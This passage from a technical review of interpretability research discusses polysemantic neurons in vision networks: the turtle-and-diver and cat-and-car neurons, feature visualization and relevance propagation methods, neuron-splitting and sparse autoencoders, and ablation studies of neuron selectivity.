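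The method also kept producing similar pictures for this neuron, although it was supposed to draw each facet separately. When the researchers started from an average of human faces or of cars, the optimization still ended with something like a turtle wearing goggles. A second neuron in fc6, number 461, gave a yellow dog combined with a bathtub, even when the starting image showed a white photocopier or a truck. Two neurons in fc7 were also consistent, but their pictures were not hybrids. One always gave an arch and the other a bird resembling a quail.

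The top 15 images are better evidence of what a neuron detects than the top 1,000. Suppose a neuron responds perfectly to ten categories and nothing else. With 50 validation images per category, only 500 of its top 1,000 images would belong to those categories, and the rest would be the next highest-ranked images, however weakly they excite the neuron. The real number of suitable images would be somewhat higher, since objects also appear in photographs with other labels. The bells and trucks may therefore be much weaker responses than the turtles and divers. The average activation for each cluster would help to settle this, but Nguyen and colleagues showed only sample images. They also tried selecting between 25 and 150 images per neuron and reported that the pictures looked no better, but this does not show whether the bells and trucks were still there.

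### Possible explanations

The simplest explanation Nguyen and colleagues considered for the hybrid was that the clusters mixed different kinds of images. With k = 10 clusters, each contains 100 images on average, so turtles and divers might have ended up in the same one. The average of that cluster's images would then be a blend, and using more clusters might have removed the hybrid.

Their other results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. When they tested output neurons, starting from a blend of two facets usually produced an image of only one, so an impure cluster should not normally lead to a hybrid. The turtle with goggles also appeared when they started from an average image of faces or cars, which contained neither turtles nor divers. Finer clusters would change only the generated pictures, because photographs of turtles and photographs of divers excite the neuron however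 the researchers sort them.

Another possibility was that the neuron detects an abstract concept, which the researchers called "something underwater". This concept fits everything they listed from the top 15 images. Such a neuron would be useful because the network could use it to recognize many categories, and the researchers noted that only the final layer has to separate them. But a metal bell, a human head and a truck are not underwater. Either these responses are too weak to matter, like those of the ostrich neuron to lizards, or the concept is wrong.

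The neuron might also be a true amalgam, responding to turtles, divers and other things that no property unites. Nguyen and colleagues did not say why a network would learn such a neuron, beyond the fact that later neurons use it to classify many types of image. Compression would be one reason, but it works best for features that rarely occur together. Turtles and divers are both found underwater, sometimes in the same photograph, which makes their pairing less puzzling than the neuron's other responses but also makes them much worse candidates for compression than turtles and trucks.

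The last explanation was that the neuron belongs to a distributed code, in which a pattern across many neurons, rather than any single neuron, stands for a concept. In the caption to the pictures, the researchers called this likely and described the code as one of abstract concepts, which combines the wrong-unit reading with the abstraction reading. If they were right, the neuron would help represent many concepts, and a picture of it alone would not show a whole concept. Their experiments could not confirm this because they covered only single neurons. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) note that activation maximization also works for groups of neurons. Applying the same six steps to combinations of neurons in fc6 might have shown whether some of them respond to turtles and not to divers.

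### Tracing the response back to the pixels

A photograph of a scuba diver contains water, a mask, a human body and perhaps some fish. To find out which of these excited the neuron, Nguyen and colleagues used two methods that work backwards from an activation to the pixels. Because these methods don't start from random images, they avoid the uncertainties of the optimization.

The first, often called Deconv, comes from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). It keeps the activation of the chosen neuron, sets all others in the layer to zero, and passes the result back down through the network, using the same weights in reverse. This produces a pattern of pixels that resembles the parts of the image responsible for the activation.

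The second method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides the activation among its causes. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10, of which 6 came from one neuron in the layer below, 3 from another and 1 from a third. LRP gives them relevance scores of 6, 3 and 1, then divides each score in the same way among the neurons below. In its simplest form, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

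where Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer, xᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the lower layer and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. The scores still add up to 10 when they reach the pixels, where they form a heatmap.

The Deconv images were too noisy to show which regions mattered. The LRP heatmaps were clearer but still difficult to interpret. For the turtle and diver neuron, they highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, but also of a bell, human heads and car wheels. Most of these images contained a circular outline of varying size that vaguely resembled goggles. This suggested another explanation, that the neuron detects curved lines in roughly that shape wherever they occur.

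A goggle detector would be a pure neuron with a dull meaning. That reading would explain why the neuron responds to bells and wheels, which "something underwater" does not, and why the optimization always drew goggles. But a heatmap shows which pixels matter, not what the neuron detects in them. The rim of a bell would light up whether the neuron was responding to bells or to curves. Pictures of plain rings, of goggles on a table, and of sharks with no circular outline in view would have been a better test.

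The two versions of the paper describe the result differently. In the version for a workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the neuron may be an amalgam but has a main facet, which they call "turtle with goggles". They say the same of many other neurons in fc6 and fc7, each of which has one dominant picture. In the preprint, they write instead that it is "unclear exactly what feature this neuron detects". In both versions, they leave open whether the neuron is an amalgam, a detector of something abstract or part of a distributed code, and call for more research.

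The dominant picture is weaker evidence of a main facet than it seems, because the stuffed peppers show that optimization can move away from a facet the neuron may respond to when another is easier to reach. Still, optimization for the ostrich neuron also returned to one picture from unrelated starts, and that picture did show what the neuron was for. If the same is true here, "turtle with goggles" could be the neuron's real meaning, with bells and trucks as stray responses, which would favour the noise reading. To keep the optimization from leaving a facet, the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the average image, measured by the activations in a high layer such as fc7, but their first experiments with it brought no improvement.

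Black and colleagues credit this paper with the earliest mention of polysemanticity they could find in machine learning. They cite the supplementary figure in the preprint that shows clusters of images for four neurons in fc6 and fc7. The workshop version numbers its figures differently, so the same number there refers to a figure of bell peppers. The credit is fair in that Nguyen and colleagues described neurons with seemingly unrelated facets and asked what they were, but they didn't show that the facets were unrelated, since they never ruled out a common property.

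### How many facets, and how different?

The algorithm does not determine how many facets a neuron has. Nguyen and colleagues set the number of clusters, k, by hand, so every neuron gets ten pictures whether it has two facets or thirty. If it has only two, k-means will split them further, and the pictures will show differences that may not matter. Some facets of a neuron with thirty will have to share a cluster. A large cluster may contain the most typical images, or it may be a jumble that k-means could not divide. The researchers called finding the true number of facets automatically an important open question.

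Some later methods avoid counting a neuron's facets. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) divides the examples that excite a neuron into two clusters. It represents each example as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, adds up the lists in each cluster, and measures how far the two totals point in different directions. The larger the difference in direction, the more polysemantic the neuron. Two clusters are enough to test whether the examples fall into two groups with different meanings. But people still choose the number of clusters, and a neuron with five unrelated facets will have them all grouped into two.

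Counting a neuron's facets correctly does not show whether they belong together, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) illustrates with language models. A neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons has three clusters with a shared meaning, cutlery, while one that fires for dice and poetry has two clusters without one. The paper acknowledges that "shared meaning" is currently subjective and leaves a formal definition to future research. The underwater neuron falls somewhere between these examples, because turtles and divers share a setting but are not varieties of the same thing, the way forks and spoons are.

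In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues list starting images among several ways to get varied pictures from one neuron. Another is to add noise at every step. A third is to activate a second neuron at the same time. For example, maximizing "bird" together with "apron" gives a different bird from maximizing it with "candles". A fourth, which *Feature Visualization* introduced in 2017 as an alternative to sorting photographs into clusters, is to reward the optimization for making pictures that differ from one another. The survey describes all these methods as having limited success. Each adds settings that someone has to choose, and a reward for difference also requires deciding how different two pictures should be and how to measure the difference.

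## A neuron that responds to cats and cars, 2017

Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert presented the best-known mixed neuron, unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, in *Feature Visualization* in November 2017. It came to light when they generated several pictures for a neuron and rewarded the pictures for differing from one another. The pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. The article has only a few sentences on the neuron, and most of the argument about what it detects came later.

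### Several pictures at once

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues sorted photographs into clusters to get a different starting image for each facet. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead optimized several images together. Each image had to excite the neuron, and a "diversity term" lowered the total score when the images resembled each other. They took their measure of similarity from style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the style of a painting.

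The measure compares every pair of channels in a layer. If aᵢ(p) is the activation of channel i at position p in the picture, then

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p), summed over all positions p

These numbers form a table called the Gram matrix. An entry is large when two channels fire strongly in the same places. Suppose that at three positions, a channel that responds to fur has activations of 2, 0 and 1, and a channel that responds to whiskers has activations of 1, 0 and 3. Their entry is 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×3 = 5. If the fur and whiskers move together to another part of the picture, the sum stays the same. The Gram matrix therefore records which patterns occur together, but not where they occur.

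The diversity term compares the Gram matrices of the images being optimized:

C = − Σₐ Σ_b≠ₐ (Gₐ · G_b) / (‖Gₐ‖ ‖G_b‖)

Here Gₐ is the Gram matrix of image a, written out as one long list. Each fraction is the cosine between two such lists. The cosine is 1 if two images contain the same combinations of patterns in the same proportions, and close to 0 if they have almost none in common. Four identical images would give C = −12, because the sum counts each of the six pairs twice.

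The optimization maximizes C together with the activations, so adding a second cat in a different corner may raise the total score less than adding a car. Suppose a cat picture gives an activation of 10 and a car picture 9, the similarity is 0.9 between two cats and 0.2 between a cat and a car, and C has a weight of 2. Two cats score 20 − 2×1.8 = 16.4, and a cat with a car scores 19 − 2×0.4 = 18.2. If the weight is 3, even a picture with an activation of 7 beats a second cat, by 15.8 to 14.6, if it is as different from the first cat as the car is. Details that don't increase the neuron's activation can also raise the score by making the pictures less alike. The article warns that the term can cause unrelated artefacts, such as eyes, to appear, and can make the pictures differ in unnatural ways.

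Just before unit 55, the article shows the same method applied to unit 9 in layer mixed5a, which responds to balls. Optimization with the diversity term produced several types of ball but did not cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls. The researchers thought that methods based on sorting photographs could split facets more naturally, but might be less useful for predicting how a network behaves on different data. They thought the ball neuron represented a mostly coherent idea, while unit 55 was one of the neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas."

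"Feature Visualization" concluded that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks, which is the wrong-unit reading. The article then explored combinations of neurons. For example, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a black and white mosaic. The article did not suggest that the network had put cats and cars in one neuron to save space.

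*Feature Visualization*'s comments on the rest of the layer make the abstraction reading more plausible. Its appendix shows every channel from mixed3a to mixed5b and notes that neurons reacting to several unrelated concepts begin to appear in mixed4d. In mixed4e, many neurons react to multiple concepts, but these are "usually still visually similar". One neuron reacts to both satellite dishes and sombreros, which are wide, round and shallow. Another reacts to turtle shells and fretted instruments. If most other neurons in unit 55's layer combine things that look alike, the fronts of cars may also look like cats in some way.

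### Do cats and cars have something in common?

Olah, Schubert and four other researchers returned to the neuron in *Zoom In* in 2020. They described it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and did not mention foxes. They argued that the neuron does not detect some subtle property that cats and cars share, because the optimized images should then show that property. The images instead show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny fronts of cars.

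This is a good argument against the idea that the neuron detects a simple visual property shared by cats and cars. A detector for pairs of shiny discs would explain the eyes and the headlights, but whiskers and furry legs would not increase its activation, so the optimization would be unlikely to produce them. The same is true of detectors for most other shapes and textures that a car might share with a cat's face.

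The variety of the cat and car neuron's pictures is a weaker argument against it detecting a broad property than against it detecting a narrow one. The ball neuron's pictures also show different things, and someone who had never come across the idea of a ball might take them for an arbitrary collection. The diversity term makes the pictures differ whether or not a neuron has a single meaning, and people call the ball neuron coherent because they already have a concept that covers all of its facets.

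Networks sometimes use properties that people would not have thought of. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a family of neurons that they later named high-low frequency detectors. These respond to fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other, which seems to help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The researchers found this simple in retrospect, but nobody had listed it beforehand as something a network might detect. Unit 55 might also respond to a property that nobody has thought of. The optimized images make this less likely, because the property would have to cover whiskers, furry legs and car fronts, but they don't rule it out.

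Researchers can at least test a proposed property on new images. The introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons*, from AISafety.info, uses "sleekness" as an example. If unit 55 detected sleekness, snakes and ferrets should excite it too. According to the article, researchers have run such experiments on similar neurons and found that only cats and cars excited them, but it does not name any of the experiments.

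More evidence could come from the network's weights. For curve detectors, Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence, including tests on artificial curves, the weights that feed the neurons and a hand-built version of the circuit. For unit 55, they relied on feature visualization and did not show whether separate detectors for cat parts and car parts feed into it. Elsewhere in *Zoom In*, they followed the weights from a different neuron, a car detector, and proposed compression based on that circuit.

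Later retellings describe unit 55 more precisely than this evidence supports. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* cites Olah and colleagues for a neuron that responds to cars and cat paws "at the same time, and with the same intensity". But neither the 2017 article nor *Zoom In* gives activation values for cats and cars or claims that the two have to appear together. The relative intensity of the responses matters for the noise reading, and whether cats and cars appear together matters for compression.

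### How far to trust the pictures

The case against a shared property depends heavily on optimized images, and later work gives reasons to be careful with them. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which a neuron's optimized image is unrelated to the photographs that excite it. In one, they added a neuron to InceptionV1 that responds to feathers in photographs but whose optimized image shows a donut. A small classifier tells photographs from optimized images, which is easy because optimized images start as random noise. The new neuron then copies an existing feather neuron for photographs and a donut neuron for optimized images. When the researchers scrambled the optimized images for the whole last layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

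Nobody had tampered with the network in 2017, so a second experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, on the ordinary InceptionV1, is more relevant. They made pictures for its output neurons, whose meanings are known. If the picture for a category shows the features the network detects in photographs of that category, the picture and the photographs should activate similar neurons in the layers below. They measured the similarity with a rank correlation, scaled so that two photographs from the same category score 1 on average and two from different categories score 0. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the pictures scored roughly 0. In those layers, the activity produced by a picture made for "cat" was no more similar to the activity produced by photographs of cats than to that produced by photographs of pizzas. The score rose in the last third. The experiment did not cover pictures made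 for hidden neurons, so it does not show that the pictures of unit 55 are wrong.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit. Suppose someone knows the images that excite a neuron most and least, and both activations, and wants to predict its response to any other image. Always guessing the midpoint between the two activations gives an error of at most

(f_max − f_min) / 2

where f_max and f_min are the highest and lowest activations. Without strong assumptions about the network, no other method can guarantee a smaller error, because there is always another function with the same extremes that behaves differently in between. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be better behaved. But it means that a picture of what excites unit 55 most cannot, by itself, show what else excites it.

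These doubts do little to weaken the claim that unit 55 responds to both cats and cars, since the 2017 article also shows dataset examples. Geirhos and colleagues recommend checking optimized images against such examples, though they note that a determined person can manipulate those too. The doubts do more to weaken the claim that cats and cars share nothing relevant. Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to use feature visualization to explore ideas, not to confirm them, and ruling out a shared property because the pictures don't show it is closer to confirming. The eyes are particularly weak evidence because they are the artefact the 2017 article warned about. Whiskers and furry legs are better evidence that the unit responds specifically to cats.

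### Attempts to split the neuron

If unit 55 detects one simple property, roughly the same neurons in the layer below should excite it whether the picture shows a cat or a car. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022), Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez made this kind of comparison for other neurons. They scored connections by how much each contributes to a neuron's activation and deleted the least important. When they did this separately for different groups of images, they found that a neuron that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders had a separate circuit for each.

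In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) turned the comparison into a score for neurons in ResNet-50 that matter for at least two categories. For each category, they listed how much every neuron in the layer below contributes on average, then took the cosine similarity between the two lists. They counted a neuron as polysemantic if the score was below 0.5. Neuron 1660, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, scored 0.47.

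They then split each such neuron into two copies. They deleted the connections that mainly serve the second category from the first copy, and those that mainly serve the first category from the second copy. A third copy cancelled out whatever the first two counted twice, so the network's output stayed the same. On average, the first copy kept 114% of the original activation for its own category and −9% for the other, while the second kept 125% and −21%. The split was imperfect, and the optimized image for the clock copy still showed traces of cauliflower. *DUNE* (2026) also aims to split neurons without making the network's predictions worse.

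Two concepts can be related even if their score is low. InceptionV1's dog head detector receives left-facing and right-facing heads through separate pathways, so it might also count as polysemantic under a test like this. If cats and cars reached unit 55 through separate inputs, the unit could not be detecting a single simple pattern, but it could still be detecting a broader category that the network assembles from different parts.

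Other researchers have tried to replace mixed neurons with purer directions. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* studied Inception V3, a later relative of InceptionV1. The method takes the 100 images that excite a neuron most, groups them by their activations across the whole layer, and averages the activations in each group to get a direction. For one neuron that responds to apples and sports, the method produced two directions. The optimized image for one showed round shapes with the hollow of an apple's stem, and the image for the other showed something like a green playing field. All eight participants in a test could pick out the image that did not belong with a direction's other images.

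The number of directions depends on how finely the researchers group the images. Another Inception V3 neuron, which responds to underwater scenes and scuba divers much like the 2016 neuron, gave two directions at one setting and one at a coarser setting. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) reports a similar split of a "police van" direction that had two unrelated responses, and compares it to the cat and car neuron. The new directions were no longer at right angles. Compression would cause such overlaps, but the way the method forms its clusters might also cause them.

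For InceptionV1 itself, the main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant list, each d is a learned direction and each f is the strength of that direction in the image. Most of the f's are zero for any one image. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the network's first five layers, up to mixed3b. Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into a detector for each orientation and a third direction that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third direction was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on the f's. In these, the third direction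 was weaker and the other two were stronger.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the work to layers mixed4a to mixed4e, using autoencoders that had 16 times as many directions as the layer has neurons and used 32 of them at a time. In mixed4e, Bozoukov found directions for particular animal species. Bozoukov also reports that Gorton had obtained interpretable directions from polysemantic neurons in mixed5b, two layers above unit 55. The studies of mixed4e examined how features are distributed among the layer's parallel branches, and neither Gorton nor Bozoukov reports splitting unit 55.

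Finding a cat direction and a car direction in mixed4e would not by itself explain the neuron, because InceptionV1 has to tell cats from cars anyway and sparse autoencoders also separate related things. One of Gorton's autoencoders split a neuron for boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. A more useful test would use the formula, in which unit 55's activation is approximately the sum of each direction's strength times its weight on unit 55. If separate cat and car directions account for nearly all of the activation, a shared property is unlikely. If a direction that responds to both remains, as the double curve did at first, researchers could strengthen the penalty and see whether that direction shrinks.

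## Deleting neurons with no clear meaning, 2018

*Feature Visualization* showed that unit 55 responds to cats and cars, but not whether the network uses either response. If such mixed responses are noise, neurons without a clear meaning should contribute little, and deleting them should harm the network's performance less than deleting a neuron that responds only to cats. Morcos, Barrett and two colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested a version of this prediction in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They deleted neurons from three image classifiers and found that the ones with the clearest preferences mattered no more than the rest.

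### Selective and "confusing" neurons

To measure how clear a neuron's preference is, Morcos and colleagues adapted an index from neuroscience. They averaged the neuron's activation over the test images in each class, such as "cat" or "ship", and compared the class with the highest average to all the others:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for the other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. One that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

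The smallest of the three networks had two hidden layers and classified the MNIST digits. An 11-layer convolutional network classified CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a 50-layer ResNet classified ImageNet. To delete a neuron, the researchers fixed its activation at zero for every image. They then measured how much the network's error on test images increased. They had also tried fixing the activation at the neuron's average, but this did more damage.

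In the digit network, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was 0.095. A correlation of 1 would mean that more selective neurons always matter more, and 0 would mean no relationship. Deleting many of the highly selective neurons had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of this relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In the ImageNet network, selective neurons mattered no more than others. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reported that removing selective neurons can improve classification.

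A neuron with some information about many classes gets a low selectivity score, so Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about an image's class. Mutual information was also generally a poor guide to a neuron's importance.

DeepMind's summary for general readers, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* by Morcos and Barrett (2018), reported that "cat neurons" were no more important than "confusing neurons". A diagram showed a confusing neuron responding to some pictures but not others in a seemingly random set that included a burger, a giraffe, a house and a plane. The experiment had not identified any polysemantic neurons, although the neuron in the diagram resembles one.

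### What the index leaves out

A neuron with low class selectivity may still respond to only one feature. An edge detector, for example, responds about equally to cats, ships and trucks because they all have edges. Its class selectivity index is therefore close to 0, even though its meaning is obvious.

A mixed neuron can also have a fairly high score. Suppose a neuron in the CIFAR-10 network averages 0.9 for cats, 0.9 for cars and 0.1 for each of the other eight classes. The mean for the classes other than cats is (0.9 + 8 × 0.1) / 9, or about 0.19, so the index is about 0.65. That is much closer to the cat neuron's score of 0.8 than to the edge detector's. A neuron with the same averages for cats and dogs instead of cats and cars would also score 0.65, although its two classes are related.

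When there are many classes, a neuron can score high and still have a very mixed response. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. If a neuron whose activation is always 0 or 1 fires for 45 images of its favourite class and five of every other class, its means are 0.9 and 0.1 and its index is 0.8. But 4,995 of the images it fires for, or 99%, are from outside the favourite class. Something similar happens in real networks. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) found 1,487 neurons in one layer of AlexNet that scored above 0.9 on a measure of this type. It also describes a neuron for which, even at the best threshold for detecting monarch butterflies, over 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else.

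The 2018 experiment compared neurons with and without a favourite class, and each group could have contained both neurons that respond to one kind of input and neurons that respond to several unrelated kinds. The result still counts against the idea that neurons without a clear preference are just noise. If they did nothing, deleting them would be harmless, and deleting selective neurons would do more damage. But the strongest evidence comes from the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network, where many unselective neurons are probably ordinary edge and texture detectors.

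Deleting a whole neuron also removes all of its responses. Unit 55 could be important because it responds to cats, while its response to cars is an accident. Splitting a neuron into two copies, as Hesse and colleagues did in 2025 with the neuron that responded to digital clocks and cauliflowers, would let researchers delete one response and keep the other.

The result also does not show which of the other three readings is right. A neuron could matter without favouring any class if it detected something abstract, carried several whole features, or carried parts of several features.

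### Networks that memorize their labels

The 2018 paper was mainly about why some networks do well on new images while others only memorize their training images. To force networks to memorize, Morcos and colleagues shuffled some or all of the training labels, so that a photograph of a ship might be labelled "frog". A network can get such labels right only by memorizing them one by one. The researchers expected memorization to use more of the network's capacity, so any given deletion would be more likely to remove something the network needed.

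The researchers deleted increasingly large random sets of neurons and tracked how accuracy on the training images fell from close to 100%. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on the true labels, although more shuffling did not always mean a faster loss. Adding random noise to all the neurons, which also disturbs directions other than single neurons, had a similar effect in the two smaller networks, so the difference isn't specific to individual neurons.

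The pattern also held without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images relative to their training images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, the correlation between resistance to deletion and test accuracy was 0.914.

Batch normalization made networks more resistant to deletion and lowered the selectivity of their neurons, while increasing the mutual information between neurons and classes. Morcos and colleagues took this as a sign that highly selective neurons might be harmful, and warned that explaining a network through such neurons, or through activation maximization, could be misleading. They added that they had measured selectivity only for classes, and that the results might not apply to neurons selective for features. In 2020, Olah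 and colleagues responded to doubts about meaningful neurons.

### Damage to particular classes

Within months, Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba published the first detailed reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to how much deleting a neuron lowers overall accuracy, but argued that most of the damage does not show up in overall accuracy. They deleted neurons from AlexNet and ResNet18 and measured accuracy on each class separately. Some of the networks classified ImageNet, and others classified Places, a collection of photographs of 365 types of scene.

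One neuron in the Places version of AlexNet responds to beds. Deleting it reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Such losses barely change overall accuracy because it is an average over 365 classes, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. Deleting a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in conv5, deleting that neuron alone lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points.

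Choosing the worst-hit class exaggerates the damage somewhat, because Places has 200 validation images per class and some of its 365 classes will lose a few points by chance. But when Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, as in Network Dissection, and deleted the rotated directions one at a time, the worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than when they deleted neurons. Chance alone cannot explain that difference. Deleting the ten neurons most important to a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while deleting random neurons had a negligible effect.

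Deleting a more selective neuron tended to reduce accuracy more on the worst-hit class, even though deleting a less selective one tended to reduce overall accuracy slightly more. This reconciles the two studies, because overall accuracy adds up the effects on all classes and so doesn't show whether a neuron matters a lot to a few classes, as selective neurons do, or a little to many, as unselective ones do.

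Results for separate classes can also show whether the network uses a neuron's different responses. Deleting one neuron in the ImageNet version of AlexNet made the network worse at recognizing ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. The neuron responds to trade signs on a white background, which are common on all three, so the abstraction reading is convincing here. Judged only by the damage to these dissimilar classes, the neuron would have looked more mixed than it is. Deletion also made the network slightly better at recognizing a few classes, but the researchers found no meaningful pattern in these gains.

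*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) extended the class-by-class test to VGG-16, another classifier trained on Places. The researchers measured how well the network separated ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Deleting four of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, which detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Deleting the 20 most important neurons reduced it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping those 20 and deleting the other 492 left the network with 77.7% accuracy on ski resorts but destroyed its accuracy on other scenes.

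The 2020 study also measured interpretability directly, with the overlap score from Network Dissection. The neurons that matched a concept best were important to many classes, and those important to one class or none matched less well. A tree detector would fit this pattern, because it is useful for many kinds of scene and so has no strong class preference. The result complicates DeepMind's claim about confusing neurons, because clearer neurons do seem to matter more widely when clarity is measured by a match with a visible concept instead of a favourite class. The noise reading remains possible, at least for neurons that match no concept and matter to no class, although a low match can also mean that the set of labels lacks the right concept.

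### Redundancy, layers and training

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) deleted neurons cumulatively because other neurons may carry the same information as a deleted one. They ordered the deletions by selectivity and by two related measures, using small fully connected networks trained on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10.

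Amjad and colleagues ranked all the neurons in a network together and confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to importance. Within a single layer, however, more selective neurons mattered more if the network used ReLU. They explained the conflict by Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. For example, two neurons in an early layer might have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and deleting them might lower accuracy by 3 and 4 points. Two neurons in a later layer might have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7, and deleting them might lower accuracy by 1 and 2 points. The more selective neuron in each layer matters more, but when the layers are combined, more selective neurons tend to matter less.

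This can't fully explain the 2018 result, because Morcos and colleagues also checked each layer separately and found no positive relationship in the later layers of their convolutional networks. The two studies used different networks and measures of selectivity, and deleting neurons one at a time may have missed an effect that appears when deletions accumulate.

Deletion has another limitation, which Leavitt and Morcos (2020) emphasized in *Selectivity considered harmful*. It shows what happens when a trained network loses a neuron that it had learned to rely on, not whether it needed to learn that kind of neuron in the first place. They therefore changed the training by adding a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

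loss = classification error − α × (mean selectivity of the neurons)

A negative α penalizes selectivity during training, and a positive α rewards it. A ResNet18 trained normally on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. A moderate penalty lowered selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with normal training, but penalties beyond that reduced accuracy by increasing amounts. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity to about a twentieth of its normal level lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the lowest strength tested.

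The networks might have kept their class selectivity by moving it from single neurons to combinations of neurons. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most class-selective combinations and found that the penalty had made those less selective too. Networks can therefore work well without strong class selectivity in either single neurons or combinations of them. This doesn't mean that they work well without pure neurons, since a network full of detectors for fur, wheels and edges would have low class selectivity and could still be easy to interpret.

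In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and found that selectivity rose sharply in the first passes through the training images, then fell in all but the last part of the network. Penalizing selectivity from the start made the final network worse, but penalizing it from the fifth pass made little difference. In the trained network, deleting selective neurons did less damage than deleting random ones, except in the last part. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that many selective neurons in the early and middle layers are left over from the start of training, which would mean that some of the neurons that are easiest to interpret are among the least useful.

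### Later tests of mixed neurons

Researchers have since tested neurons chosen for responding to several things, mostly in language models, with mixed results. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal in the Noise* that changing the activations of neurons that carry many distinct features shifts the output of two small language models more than changing those of other neurons.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared neurons that respond equally to two meanings of a word, such as a financial bank and a river bank, with neurons that respond mainly to one meaning. They silenced equally large groups of each kind by replacing the neurons' activations with their averages. Silencing the neurons for one meaning changed the model's predictions three to five times as much as silencing the others in models with up to 345 million parameters, or adjustable weights,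 but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 to 13 billion.

The neurons for both meanings carry information, even though this result seems to support the noise reading. A simple classifier could identify the word from their activations about 85% of the time, but it identified the meaning no better than chance. Ait Hou and Hwa concluded that these neurons represent the word's form and that researchers should not count them as evidence of compression. Like the edge detector, they seem mixed only when researchers sort the inputs by categories that the neurons do not represent.

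*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* tested neurons in ResNet-50, an image network, by replacing patches of images. Patches that resembled one of a neuron's facets raised its activation more than unrelated patches or matching patches in the wrong place. This makes it less likely that the facets are an artefact of sorting images, but the experiment did not test how removing the neurons affects the network.

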